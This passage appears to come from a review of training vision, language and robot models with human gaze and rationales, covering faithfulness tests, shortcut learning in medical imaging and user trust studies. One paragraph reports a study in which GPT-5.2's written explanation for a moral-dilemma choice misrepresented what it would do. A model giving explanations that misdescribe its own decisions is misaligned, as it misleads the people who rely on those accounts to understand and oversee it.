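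The number of LSTM layers affected plausibility more than the training method did. Attention was less plausible with three or five layers than with one, under every method. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the word vectors in deeper networks keep the features needed for classification but lose the differences between words. This loss would also make attention less faithful, but the team measured only plausibility and task performance.

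### Training for faithfulness as well

A loss can reward faithfulness directly. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, trained a classifier together with an extractor, a network that scores each word's importance. Their loss is

L = L_task + α_c L_comp + α_s L_suff + α_p L_plaus

L_plaus measures how far the extractor's scores are from a rationale. The middle terms are based on the deletion scores. If E(x) is the classification error on text x, and r is the set of words that the extractor ranks highest, then

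L_comp = E(x) − E(x without r)

L_suff = E(r alone) − E(x)

L_comp falls when the classifier does worse without the chosen words, and L_suff falls when it does well with only those words. Each term has a lower limit so that the classifier cannot keep reducing the loss, for example by making ever larger errors on texts without the chosen words.

Picking the top words is a yes-or-no choice with no useful gradient, so the deletion terms can't adjust the extractor's choice directly. Instead, they fit the classifier to the explanation by training it to depend on the words the extractor has chosen. Gaze supervision would need to do the same for gaze-like maps to be faithful, but an ordinary gaze penalty has no term that does this.

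The table gives results on sentences from film reviews. Agreement is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100 when every marked word ranks above all unmarked words. In the last three rows, a fixed choice of words replaced the extractor, and the classifier was trained with the deletion terms for those words.

| Source of the map | Accuracy | Agreement with rationales | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
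|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, integrated gradients, 3 steps | 93.8% | 49.9 | 0.119 | 0.258 |
| Ordinary classifier, integrated gradients, 1,000 steps | 93.8% | 58.6 | 0.278 | 0.195 |
| UNIREX, separate extractor | 93.8% | 85.8 | 0.319 | 0.167 |
| UNIREX, extractor sharing the classifier's encoder | 93.7% | 82.6 | 0.302 | 0.113 |
| Human rationales | 93.8% | 100 | 0.232 | 0.249 |
| Words outside the rationales | 93.5% | 20.5 | 0.242 | 0.357 |
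| Random words | 94.1% | 44.9 | 0.171 | 0.327 |

UNIREX produced far more plausible maps with no real loss of accuracy. Chan and colleagues mainly compared it with the 3-step version of integrated gradients, which takes about as much computation as the other methods, but this comparison makes the gain in faithfulness look larger than it is. Against the 1,000-step version, comprehensiveness rose only from 0.278 to 0.319 (± 0.090). The improvement in sufficiency was clearer, especially for the shared encoder.

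The rows with fixed words work like a cue-replacement control. Comprehensiveness and accuracy were about the same whether the classifier had learned to depend on the marked or the unmarked words. The deletion terms can therefore make a classifier sensitive to losing words that people consider irrelevant. Sufficiency was better for the marked words, probably because the unmarked words often don't contain enough information to classify the sentence.

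Chan and colleagues also trained an extractor on rationales alone, without the deletion terms. Averaged over five datasets, it had the highest plausibility and task performance of the methods that used rationales, but the lowest faithfulness. The extractor was separate from the classifier, so nothing made the classifier depend on the words the extractor chose. An attention penalty at least acts on weights that the classifier uses, so it might produce somewhat more faithful explanations.

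### Models trained on eye-tracking

There appear to be few or no published deletion tests on models trained with real eye-tracking data. The nearest work, *Faithful Attention Explainer* (Rong, Scheerer and Kasneci, 2024), uses gaze only after training. Its network writes a sentence to explain an image classifier's decision, such as why the classifier recognized a species of bird. At test time, a Grad-CAM map or recorded gaze can replace the network's attention weights.

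They scored faithfulness on the bird photographs by finding the part of the bird nearest the peak of the classifier's Grad-CAM map and checking whether the sentence described it correctly. The score rose from 39.4 to 44.3 when they also supplied Grad-CAM maps as the attention. Some gain was likely, since Grad-CAM was then used both to guide the sentence and to score it. They gave only an example for gaze, in which the sentence described the belly and breast that people had looked at. This is evidence that the network can describe what people looked at, but not evidence about the classifier.

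Barrett and colleagues' gaze-trained classifier needs only text after training, so researchers could delete the top-ranked words from its test tweets without recording more eye movements. They could run the same test on the versions trained with word rarity and with no cue. The MPQA result is a reason to expect little improvement in faithfulness from gaze training, because readers spread their gaze over even more of a sentence than those long rationales cover.

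### Objections to deletion tests

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) argues that deletion tests are too flawed to be the main standard for explanations of text classifiers. Removing words creates inputs unlike anything the classifier saw in training. For example, deleting "good" from "not a good film" leaves "not a film", and the classifier's confidence could drop because the phrase is odd rather than because evidence is missing.

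Networks also contain redundant pathways. If one attention head loses its input, another may supply much the same information, so a word that normally drives the prediction can seem unimportant. Researchers usually have no independent record of what the network used, so when a map scores badly, they can't tell whether the fault lies in the map or the test.

Mihaila concludes that agreement with human rationales is a more principled standard, particularly in high-stakes settings where people must understand the explanation. Nguyen and colleagues take the related view that there is room to choose a plausible attention map, since different maps can accompany the same prediction.

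Mihaila's own method, ExpNet, trains directly for plausibility. For each word, it takes the attention to and from BERT's summary token in all 12 heads of the last layer. A small network uses these 24 numbers to predict whether a person would mark the word. BERT stays frozen. Some of the training rationales came from a language model, but people annotated all the test sets. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks and tested it on a third.

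ExpNet had the best F1 agreement with human rationales on all three tasks. On hate speech it scored 0.473, compared with 0.396 for the best of twelve existing methods, and on film reviews it scored 0.398, compared with 0.350. On grammar judgments it scored 0.468, while all twelve methods scored between 0.32 and 0.36, below the 0.387 for words chosen at random.

These scores show that BERT's attention contains information about which words people would mark, but not that BERT relies on those words. Suppose BERT classifies "Dull Spielberg" by the director's name. ExpNet could still highlight "dull", because it was trained to find the words people mark. BERT is frozen, so training on rationales can't correct its use of the name either. Mihaila also trained and tested ExpNet only on predictions that BERT got right, which leaves out the mistakes, where explanations would be most needed. Mihaila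 recommends treating ExpNet's output as aligned with annotators' reasoning, not as ground truth.

Plausibility doesn't have a single ground truth either. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) points out that attention training usually merges annotators' highlighting by majority vote, which hides reasonable disagreement about both the label and the evidence. In HateXplain, the three annotators each chose a different label for 919 posts. The flaws in deletion tests are a reason to be cautious about their scores, but agreement with people still doesn't measure what a model uses.

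### Repairing the tests

Training on incomplete texts, as Chan and colleagues do, makes the test inputs more familiar to the classifier. But it also trains the classifier on the score that the test later measures, and Hsia and colleagues showed that this score can rise while the maps stay the same.

Comparing a map's score with the score for randomly chosen words removes much of this effect. In Hsia's experiment, the comprehensiveness of the attention maps rose steeply, but their advantage over random words grew only from 0.17 to 0.24. The published hate-speech tables have no scores for random words, so they don't show whether the maps improved or the network became more sensitive to any deletion.

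Another fix is to retrain after deletion. Researchers remove the highest-ranked words from every training and test text, train a new network on what remains, and measure how far its accuracy falls. Because the new network was trained on texts with words missing, unfamiliar inputs no longer explain a drop.

However, the result describes the new network. Suppose every negative review contains both "dull" and "boring", and the original network uses only "dull". A faithful map highlights "dull", but when that word is deleted, the new network can learn to use "boring" and be just as accurate, so the map gets a bad score.

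The opposite error is also possible. In the bird experiment described earlier, gaze maps did better on a similar test than the original classifier's own saliency maps, although gaze contains no information about that classifier.

Synthetic data can provide the missing ground truth. In Pruthi and colleagues' gender task, the pronouns alone determined the labels, so if an accurate network's attention map gave the pronouns almost no weight, researchers could conclude that the map was wrong without deleting any words.

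A similar test would suit gaze supervision. Researchers could begin each review with "the" or "a" and let that word alone determine the label. Readers often skip such short words, so a gaze map would give them little weight. If a gaze-trained network learned the rule perfectly but its attention still favored the adjectives, its attention map would be plausible but unfaithful. A network that passed the test might still have an unfaithful map on ordinary reviews, where many words predict the same label and the gaze penalty conflicts less directly with the task.

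## Tests for shortcuts in medical imaging and robot control

Medical images contain shortcuts that nobody added on purpose. *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) recounts a case in which networks detected pneumonia very accurately on chest X-rays from one group of hospitals but much less accurately on those from others. The networks had learned to predict the disease from a hospital-specific metal token in the corner of the scans.

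Small datasets make this more likely, and medical datasets are small because specialists have to label them. Ma and colleagues used a collection of 410 mammograms, and Beckmann and Risse used three public chest X-ray collections of roughly 1,000 to 3,000 images each. Gaze is attractive here because radiologists have to look at the images anyway, and on a chest X-ray they spend most of that time on the lungs and heart. Robot control has a similar difficulty, because every demonstration takes a person's time and the camera records much that is irrelevant to the task.

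### Changing the shortcut

Suppose most scans with a token show pneumonia and most without one don't. To test whether a network relies on the token, a researcher can cover it, move it to another corner, or swap it by pasting it onto healthy scans and covering it on diseased ones, so that relying on it gives the wrong diagnosis. If the swap lowers an ordinary network's accuracy from 90 to 60 percent, but a gaze-trained network's only from 90 to 85, gaze training has reduced reliance on the token.

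The same test can expose an unfaithful map. If the gaze-trained network also fell to 60 percent while its heat map showed only the lungs, the map would omit the feature that decided many of the predictions. Neither the heat map alone nor accuracy on new scans from the same hospitals can reveal this, because the map would look just as good on a network that used the lungs, and the token still predicts the disease at those hospitals.

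In this test, the researcher knows in advance that the token is not a valid reason for any diagnosis, whereas in an ordinary deletion test nobody knows which parts of the input the model ought to use. But the test covers only shortcuts that somebody has thought of. A network could stop using the token and start using, say, the brightness typical of one hospital's scanner.

### Gaze-guided networks for X-rays and mammograms

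Ma and colleagues designed their network, EG-ViT, to keep it from relying on shortcuts. It divides an image into 196 patches, keeps the 49 the radiologist looked at most, and blanks the rest. If the radiologist ignored the corner, this removes the token. But just before the last layer, the network adds all the original patches back to preserve the overall context, so the last layer can still use the corner.

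They tested EG-ViT on INbreast, a set of mammograms with gaze data from one radiologist, and on SIIM-ACR, a set of 1,170 chest X-rays with gaze data from three. Of the X-rays, 268 show a collapsed lung. AUC is the area under the ROC curve, multiplied here by 100, so random guessing scores 50.

| Network | INbreast, accuracy | SIIM-ACR, accuracy | SIIM-ACR, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, no mask | 83.13% | 81.20% | 74.46 |
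| Same, keeping the patches its Grad-CAM map ranks highest | 83.13% | 82.40% | 64.18 |
| Same, keeping one block around the gaze peak | 79.52% | 84.00% | 65.90 |
| EG-ViT, keeping the 49 most-viewed patches | 92.77% | 85.60% | 74.10 |
| Larger transformer, no mask | 87.95% | 86.00% | 86.67 |
| ResNet-50, no mask | 91.57% | 69.17% | 69.25 |

On the mammograms, keeping the 49 most-viewed patches raised accuracy, but keeping one block around the gaze peak lowered it. Keeping the patches that Grad-CAM ranked highest made no difference, so EG-ViT's gain depended on where the radiologist had looked. The gain was about 8 of 83 test images, and ResNet-50, which used no gaze data, came within one image of EG-ViT. On the chest X-rays, accuracy rose but AUC did not, and the larger transformer had higher accuracy and AUC without gaze data.

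To look for shortcuts, Ma and colleagues compared the Grad-CAM maps of the small transformer and EG-ViT by eye. They judged EG-ViT's map clearly better on 264 of the 410 mammograms. In 151 of those, it had moved away from irrelevant areas such as the edge of the background, and in 113 it put more emphasis on the region the radiologist had looked at. They conclude that EG-ViT "successfully rectifies" shortcut learning. But they did not alter the background and measure the effect on the diagnosis, so the count shows only that the maps became more plausible. Blanking most of the background before the first layer would probably make the maps more plausible anyway.

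Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Following the Diagnostic Trace*, use a graph network called VCC-Net. It links each image region to the regions most similar to it in appearance and in how much attention a radiologist would give them. Part of the network learns to predict that attention, so VCC-Net needs no gaze data at test time. They tested it on SIIM-ACR and on their own tuberculosis dataset, for which they recorded a radiologist's mouse movements instead of gaze. They also varied the source of the attention maps, so this is one of the few medical studies here with a cue-replacement control.

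| Source of the attention map | SIIM-ACR accuracy (eye-tracking) | Tuberculosis accuracy (mouse-tracked) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.20% | 88.40% |
| Random | 82.40% | 90.85% |
| Radiologists | 86.00% | 91.32% |
| Predicted by the network | 88.40% | 92.41% |

On SIIM-ACR, real gaze helped but random maps did not. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.4 percent, which suggests a test set of 250 images, so the gap between gaze and random maps would be about nine images. On the tuberculosis scans, the gain was 2.45 points with random maps and 2.92 with the radiologist's maps. Predicted attention did better than the radiologists' own on both datasets. Wu and colleagues attribute this to radiologists sometimes looking at healthy structures that seem suspicious. However, the part of the model that predicts attention is also trained on the diagnosis labels, so some of its advantage may come from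 them.

Wu and colleagues claim that VCC-Net is more interpretable, and as evidence they show Grad-CAM images in which it highlights the diseased area better than other networks do. They don't test the network by altering a shortcut either. The control shows that the content of real gaze can improve accuracy, but it doesn't show that the network stopped using irrelevant features.

Even the accuracy comparisons are unreliable. An ordinary ResNet-18 scored 71.67 percent on SIIM-ACR in Ma's experiments and 83.20 percent in Wu's. GazeGNN, a graph network that takes a radiologist's gaze as an input, had a published accuracy of 83.18 percent on about 1,000 chest X-rays, but it averaged 71.02 percent when Beckmann and Risse retrained it under their own protocol. Changing the training procedure alone shifted accuracy by about 12 points, which is more than any gain from gaze in these studies.

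### GazeX

*Seeing Through Experts' Eyes* (Lee, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses radiologists' gaze to train GazeX, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters that writes chest X-ray reports and answers questions about the scans. The gaze data come from REFLACX, a set of 3,032 recordings in which five radiologists dictated their findings while an eye tracker followed their gaze. For each finding, the team clustered the fixations from the 2.5 seconds before the radiologist mentioned it.

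GazeX trains on three tasks built from these clusters. It learns to predict the center and outline of the clusters for a given finding, to follow the radiologist's path from cluster to cluster, and to put shuffled clusters back in order.

On test scans, the centers GazeX predicted correlated with the radiologists' at 0.629 horizontally and 0.626 vertically. The correlations for Qwen2-VL, the general model GazeX is based on, were 0.437 and 0.370. The team had also tuned Qwen2-VL on boxes drawn from radiologists' gaze clusters, so the gap measures what GazeX's fuller training adds, not the effect of training on gaze versus no gaze.

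Both models received the correct findings and had to predict where radiologists had looked. The correlations therefore measure gaze prediction. They don't indicate which part of the scan GazeX uses when it makes the finding itself. A model could also predict many centers fairly well from the name of the finding, because fluid around the lungs, for example, usually collects at the bottom.

The team then removed the three training tasks one at a time. Precision, recall and F1 for the diagnoses in the reports fell each time, and fell most without the path or the ordering task. The gaze tasks evidently made the reports more accurate. Training a version on the same tasks with shuffled gaze would show whether this depended on the radiologists' gaze or just on extra training with X-rays and findings.

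Lee, Jing and colleagues describe the highlighted regions as evidence that a clinician can verify. A clinician can check whether a region contains the finding, but to learn whether GazeX relied on that region, a researcher would have to replace it with healthy tissue in the image and see whether the finding disappeared from the report.

### Search and evidence in one recording

A radiologist has to search the whole scan before reporting anything, and one reading often covers several findings. Lee, Go and colleagues (2026), in *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography*, measured how much this affects gaze maps for individual findings. They built maps in several ways for 987 findings from REFLACX, where radiologists had also drawn ellipses around the abnormalities, and checked whether each map's highest point fell inside the ellipse. Half of the recordings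 contained more than 114 fixations.

| How the map weights the fixations | Highest point inside the ellipse |
|---|---|
| By duration, over the whole recording | 40.6% |
| No fixations, only the usual location of this type of finding | 50.4% |
| By duration, from 1.5 seconds before the radiologist's sentence to its end | 62.1% |
| By timing, usual location, and words such as "left" or "upper" | 78.9% |
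| By a small trained network | 82.5% |

A map of the whole recording located findings less accurately than a map that ignored the recording. The radiologists had seen the abnormalities, since 99.5 percent of the recordings had at least one fixation inside the ellipse, but most of their looking served other purposes. A network that learned to match a map of the whole recording would put much of its weight on places the radiologist had checked and ruled out.

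The better maps depended on the individual recording. When the researchers substituted recordings of other patients with the same finding and similar location words, the trained network's accuracy fell by 28 percentage points. Its advantage over the simpler combination of cues is less certain. The advantage was 3.5 points (95 percent interval, 0.7 to 6.3) when every finding counted equally, but it was not significant in a test that weighted every patient equally. The two methods' maps also overlapped the ellipses about equally well. Lee, Go and colleagues have not yet used the maps to train a diagnostic model.

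Imprecise gaze data may still be good enough to remove some shortcuts. A gaze mask can hide a shortcut in the corner of a scan even if the radiologist's eyes wandered all over the lungs, but it fails when the shortcut lies where radiologists look. Suppose many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain. The drain predicts the diagnosis without being a sign of the disease, but a gaze mask would keep it because radiologists look at it to check its position.

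### Causal confusion in games and driving

Researchers who train game and robot agents have tested shortcuts more directly. Many of these agents learn by behavioral cloning, in which a network learns to predict what an expert did from what the expert saw. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. The light is on in every recording of braking, so a network can learn to brake when it is on and ignore the traffic lights. This mistake, called causal confusion, would make the network fail on the road, where the dashboard light comes on only after someone has braked.

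They define an agent as robust if, for all values s, t and t′,

P(π(o) | do(S = s, T = t)) = P(π(o) | do(S = s, T = t′))

where π(o) is the action the agent chooses for image o, S is everything that should determine the action, and T is everything else. The word "do" means that someone sets the values deliberately. Switching the dashboard light on or off in the same traffic must not change what the agent does, so the definition is a formal version of the shortcut test.

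Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that matching gaze makes an agent robust if the expert's gaze doesn't depend on T and all of the network's image features can be recovered from the gaze map alone. They acknowledge that a useful agent can't meet the second condition, because it has to know more than where the expert looked. A gaze map may show that the driver looked at the traffic light, but not whether it was red. The proof therefore doesn't cover the agents they trained, and the evidence for matching gaze comes from experiments.

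An earlier method is the coverage-based gaze loss (CGL) of Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*. It adds this term to the loss:

CGL = Σᵢ gᵢ ln(gᵢ / fᵢ)

Here g is the gaze map and f is the activity of the network's last convolutional layer at each location, scaled to sum to 1. This is Pani and Yang's divergence with the two maps swapped, so it mainly penalizes low activity where people looked. If all the gaze is on the ball and the network splits its activity equally between the ball and something irrelevant, the term is only ln 2, or about 0.69. It grows without limit as the activity at the ball approaches zero.

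Saran and colleagues tested CGL on 20 Atari games, using gaze maps from a network trained on players' eye movements. To create causal confusion, they printed the previous action on the game images. Players often repeat actions, so the previous action predicts the next one well, but an agent that only repeats itself plays badly. Adding the text lowered scores by an average of 47.8 percent for ordinary cloning and 34.0 percent for CGL.

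GABRIL penalizes the squared difference between a gaze map and the network's activity, so it penalizes activity in the wrong place as much as missing activity. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded where players looked in 15 Atari games, then tested GABRIL on those games with and without a display of the previous action. The last column of the table is calculated from their scores for each game. The OREO method hides whole objects at random during training and uses no gaze data.

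| Method | Gain over cloning, normal games | Gain over cloning, with the display | Share of the normal score kept with the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | – | – | 70% |
| CGL | 1.4% | 0.8% | 70% |
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% | 69% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% | 78% |

OREO and GABRIL improved normal play equally, but only GABRIL lost less than ordinary cloning when the display was present. It kept a larger share of its score in 13 of the 15 games. This is good evidence that gaze supervision changed what the agents relied on, which comparing normal scores alone would not have shown. GABRIL was still far from eliminating the loss, and its score fell by 61 percent in the game DemonAttack.

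CGL's earlier advantage did not reappear. The cause is unclear because the two studies used different games and recordings, but a natural explanation is that CGL does not penalize activity in places people ignored.

Neither study shows that the agents' maps are faithful, because both compare agents trained with the display to agents trained without it. A test closer to the definition of faithfulness would take one trained agent, change only the displayed action in a frame, and count how often the agent's choice changes. If the choice changed often while the activity map showed nothing at the display, the map would be unfaithful.

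The studies also do not show how much of the benefit depends on real gaze. Saran and colleagues replaced gaze with maps of on-screen movement for a related type of agent, but only in normal games. These maps also raised scores, though less than gaze did. In the games with a display, a shuffled gaze map might work nearly as well as a real one, since players would usually look at the game, not the display.

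Banayeeanzade and colleagues also trained agents to drive in a simulator, on ten tasks chosen because they were likely to cause causal confusion. GABRIL improved on ordinary cloning by 8.2 percent on familiar routes and 8.5 percent on new ones. The researchers did not add or remove a specific shortcut, so these gains are evidence only of better driving. They call the agent more interpretable because its activity map highlights cyclists and oncoming cars, but the loss trained that map to resemble gaze.

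### Distracting objects in robot tasks

For robots, the usual test adds irrelevant objects to the scene. *ActGaze* (2026), which learns gaze maps through interventions on the images, placed extra LEGO bricks around the one its robot had to use. The robot succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts, compared with 13 without ActGaze. Under strong lighting, both methods succeeded in 11. A difference of two attempts is too small to show that the robot relied less on its surroundings.

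Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2025) report a larger effect in *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* They recorded where people looked as they put cutlery in a cup or on a rest, either with their own hands or with equipment that imitates a robot. They trained a gaze-prediction network on each set of recordings and applied each network to the same robot demonstrations. They then scrambled the parts of the training images away from the predicted gaze point and trained a separate robot policy for each source of gaze. The table gives the number of successes in 16 attempts.

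| Source of the gaze | Picking up, familiar scene | Picking up, distractors | Placing, familiar scene | Placing, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 7 | 3 | 15 | 6 |
| People using their hands | 12 | 11 | 16 | 13 |
| People holding a robot gripper | 12 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| People operating a robot remotely | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Without gaze, adding distractors cut the robot's successful pickups from 7 to 3 and its successful placements from 15 to 6. With gaze from people using their hands, pickups fell from 12 to 11 and placements from 16 to 13, so the policy evidently depended less on the rest of the scene. As in the clothing experiments of Dembinsky and colleagues, the human cue altered the training images instead of adding a penalty.

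Gaze from remote operators made the robot perform much worse than no gaze at all. People who did the task by hand looked mostly at the cutlery or the cup, while remote operators often watched the robot's gripper to see what it was doing. The robot already receives the gripper's position from its own sensors, so gaze on the gripper adds little information. Ishida and colleagues note that less accurate gaze points in training could be another cause, since gaze divided among several objects is harder to predict.

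## Whether people understand the trained models better

Calling a gaze-trained model more interpretable means claiming that people understand it better. Researchers have tested such claims by asking people which explanation they prefer, whether they trust the model, and, in a few studies, what they predict the model will do. Only prediction measures understanding, especially when it includes the model's mistakes, because people can like an explanation and trust a model without knowing when it fails. There appear to be no published tests of how well people predict a gaze-trained model, so the evidence comes from studies of other human cues and of ordinary saliency maps.

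### Which explanation people prefer

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, compared two classifiers of film reviews. Both turn each sentence into a vector and add up the vectors using attention weights. One learned its weights from the review labels alone. The other also trained on rationales, and weighted each sentence by the probability that a person would mark it as evidence. The first classifier's accuracy was 88.5 percent and the second's was 90.0 percent.

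Crowdworkers saw two copies of a review and its classification. Each copy highlighted the three sentences that one of the classifiers had weighted most, and the workers chose the copy whose highlighting better supported the classification. The study used the 166 test reviews that both classifiers got right. Workers preferred the rationale-trained classifier's sentences for 43 percent of the reviews and the ordinary-attention classifier's sentences for 20 percent, and judged the two equal for the rest. In one negative review, the ordinary-attention classifier gave the most weight to a sentence about the plot, while the rationale-trained classifier gave the most weight to one saying that the jokes fall flat.

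The workers compared sentences with a label, which required no knowledge of the classifier. They might have been just as likely to prefer sentences picked by someone who had never seen the classifier. Their preferences therefore measure plausibility, and Zhong and colleagues found with news sentences that such preferences can favor explanations that represent the model poorly.

Strout and colleagues also noticed that, in the reviews both classifiers got wrong, the rationale-trained classifier tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while ordinary attention more often highlighted sentences that supported the right one. The reported accuracies imply only about nine such reviews, so this is weak evidence at most. Highlighting sentences that support the wrong label may well explain a mistake more faithfully, but it makes a reader who skims the highlighting less likely to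 notice the mistake.

Selvaraju and colleagues described a similar preference as trust. They used HINT to train an image-captioning network, with object outlines as the cue, and showed 42 crowdworkers its saliency maps beside those of the ordinary network. The workers found the HINT network more reasonable in 49.9 percent of 1,000 responses and the ordinary one in 33.1 percent. A second study compared attention maps for visual question answering, where HINT had used mouse-tracked maps. Of its 1,000 responses, 31 percent favored HINT and 16.5 percent favored the ordinary network.

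The captioning study computed both networks' maps for the correct caption, regardless of what the networks would have generated, so that their accuracy wouldn't influence the workers. The workers therefore never had to decide whether to believe a wrong caption, so the result can't show whether their trust was deserved.

### Trust that matches the model's record

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, measured trust against what the model actually got right. Their measure has two parts:

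- Justified positive trust is the share of the model's correct predictions that a person expected to be correct.
- Justified negative trust is the share of its wrong predictions that the person expected to be wrong.

If a model gets 80 of 100 images right, someone who believes it is always right scores 100 percent on positive trust and 0 percent on negative trust. Someone who expects success on 72 of the 80 images it gets right and failure on 12 of the 20 it gets wrong scores 90 percent on positive trust and 60 percent on negative trust. An explanation that only makes people more trusting raises positive trust and lowers negative trust.

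Researchers divided 180 people with no background in computer vision into nine groups. Everyone first studied a bird classifier's predictions. Eight groups also saw explanations, each group from a different method. Five of the methods, including Grad-CAM, LIME and LRP, produced saliency maps. People who saw these maps did not differ significantly from the group without explanations on either kind of trust. Two other methods did help. One reports how much a concept such as stripes contributed to a prediction, and the other describes a change to the image that would have led to a different prediction.

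Participants also rated the reliability of three networks of different quality, using images that all three had classified correctly. Saliency maps again helped no more than having no explanation.

Despite the title, none of these maps consisted of attention weights, and no one had trained the classifier on human cues. With about 20 people per group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit. But Akula and Zhu chose image classification because earlier work suggested that saliency maps are fairly faithful there. If so, even a faithful map may do little to help a reader understand the model, since it shows where the evidence is but not how the model used it.

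### Predicting the model's answers

Chan and colleagues showed five annotators 50 sentences from film reviews, highlighted the words that a method had ranked highest, and asked which sentiment the classifier had most likely predicted. Each method had been trained on rationales. In a separate task, annotators saw the prediction and rated how well the highlighting fit it.

| Source of the highlighting | Predictions guessed correctly | Confidence (1–4) | Fit with the prediction (1–5) |
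|---|---|---|---|
| A2R, which passes only selected words to the classifier | 41.2% | 2.83 | 2.97 |
| SGT, integrated gradients with training for sufficiency | 80.8% | 2.34 | 3.64 |
| UNIREX, integrated gradients | 72.0% | 2.00 | 3.26 |
| UNIREX, separate extractor | 83.6% | 2.77 | 3.96 |

A2R's highlighting closely matched human rationales, yet people who relied on it guessed the classifier's prediction less accurately than the 50 percent expected by chance. The classifier often predicted the wrong sentiment when the highlighted words pointed to the right one, so people who judged by those words were wrong about the classifier. They were also more confident than with any other method in the table. Because A2R's classifier receives only the words its selector picks, this result shows that highlighting can be close to what a model used and still mislead people about what the model concluded.

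The 83.6 percent for the UNIREX extractor is much higher, but the highlighting may have contributed little to it. Without any highlighting, people named the correct sentiment of 92 percent of the sentences, and this UNIREX classifier was correct on 93.8 percent of the test set. If people and the classifier make their mistakes independently, someone who ignored the highlighting and judged only the sentence would match the classifier's prediction 0.92 × 0.938 + 0.08 × 0.062 = 87 percent of the time. The study didn't test how well people predict the same classifier with and without its highlighting, so it can't show how much the highlighting helped. The annotators also agreed only weakly with one another.

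Mayne and colleagues did make that comparison for the written explanations of large language models, with other language models as the observers. The explanations helped on average, but in 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, they led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue toward four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so its explanation had sounded reasonable but gave a wrong idea of what it would do.

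### Maps that suit people and maps that suit the network

An explanation can be easy to read for reasons unrelated to the model. Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, tested people and a network on the same small pieces of images. They blacked out all but the most important 5 percent of each of 60 photographs, according to one of four sources. Two sources came from people who had classified the full images: their gaze as they deliberately looked at the relevant parts, and the outlines they drew around the area they considered most relevant. The other two were Grad-CAM and XRAI (a saliency method that highlights connected regions), both applied to a ResNet.

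In the harder of two experiments, 24 people saw a label and then a segment, and decided whether the two matched. The wrong labels were always similar to the right ones, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. In another experiment, 32 people rated how well each segment showed its category. The ResNet then classified each of the same segments into one of 365 categories. The table covers the 20 photographs of lighthouses and windmills.

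| Source of the segment | People's errors | People's rating (1–10) | Correct category among the network's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0% | 9.4 | 35% |
| Drawn outlines | 4.2% | 9.7 | 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.7 | 30% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 8.6 | 50% |

People did about equally well with the gaze segments and the drawn ones, but the network recognized far fewer of the gaze segments. Müller and colleagues suspect that the network had trouble with their shape, since gaze leaves scattered blobs while a drawing leaves one connected area. People can ignore the black gaps between blobs, but the network had probably never seen anything like them. People's ratings did not reflect this difference in recognition. If a reader finds a gaze-like map clear, it shows enough of the object for a person to recognize, but that may not be enough for the network.

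Researchers can also fit the explanation to gaze without changing the model. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this with eye-tracking data. Its method combines a network's internal features with their gradients, as Grad-CAM does, but has eight adjustable numbers that control how much positive and negative values count and how much to blur the result. Training sets these numbers so that the explanation map resembles gaze. The network's parameters don't change, so it makes the same predictions for the same reasons as before.

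For image classifiers, the new maps matched gaze better but were slightly less faithful in most deletion-type tests. For networks that detect vehicles in driving scenes, both plausibility and most measures of faithfulness improved. For one detector, YOLOv5s, the correlation with gaze rose from 0.36 to 0.69. Its insertion score, which measures how much confidence returns as the highlighted parts are added to a black image, rose from 0.010 to 0.084.

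Most of that gain came from the blur, which by itself brought the two figures to 0.67 and 0.081. The original maps for this detector highlighted only small areas, and the blur widened them. A blur whose width was chosen without eye-tracking data might have worked as well.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether more gaze-like maps of individual driving scenes were more faithful. Before any fitting to gaze, the correlation between similarity to gaze and the insertion score was 0.09 for one detector and 0.18 for the other. Similarity to gaze didn't correlate significantly with the deletion score for either detector. A reader therefore couldn't judge an individual map's faithfulness by how human it looked. The study defined plausibility as similarity to gaze and didn't ask any readers to use the maps.

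### Trust in wrong answers

The main worry about human-looking maps is that they make wrong answers more convincing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites recent studies in which people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong, and warns that this may make errors harder to detect. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that a person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct. A developer who trains explanations to be plausible has a different goal from that person, which the paper calls an ethical issue.

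Many studies count any rise in trust as a success. But *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on user trust, points out that explanations should also help people recognize false predictions. HINT's captioning study and Strout's main comparison could not test whether explanations did this, because neither asked people to judge a model's mistakes.

There is still a good case for plausibility. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists it as a desirable property because people more readily accept and interpret an explanation that fits what they know. In Müller's experiments with photographs of offices and dining rooms, people made errors on 16.2 percent of the XRAI segments, compared with 6.2 percent of the gaze segments. XRAI often picked out a computer screen that, without its surroundings, looked like a dark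 square. People couldn't have learned much from that segment even if the network had used the screen.

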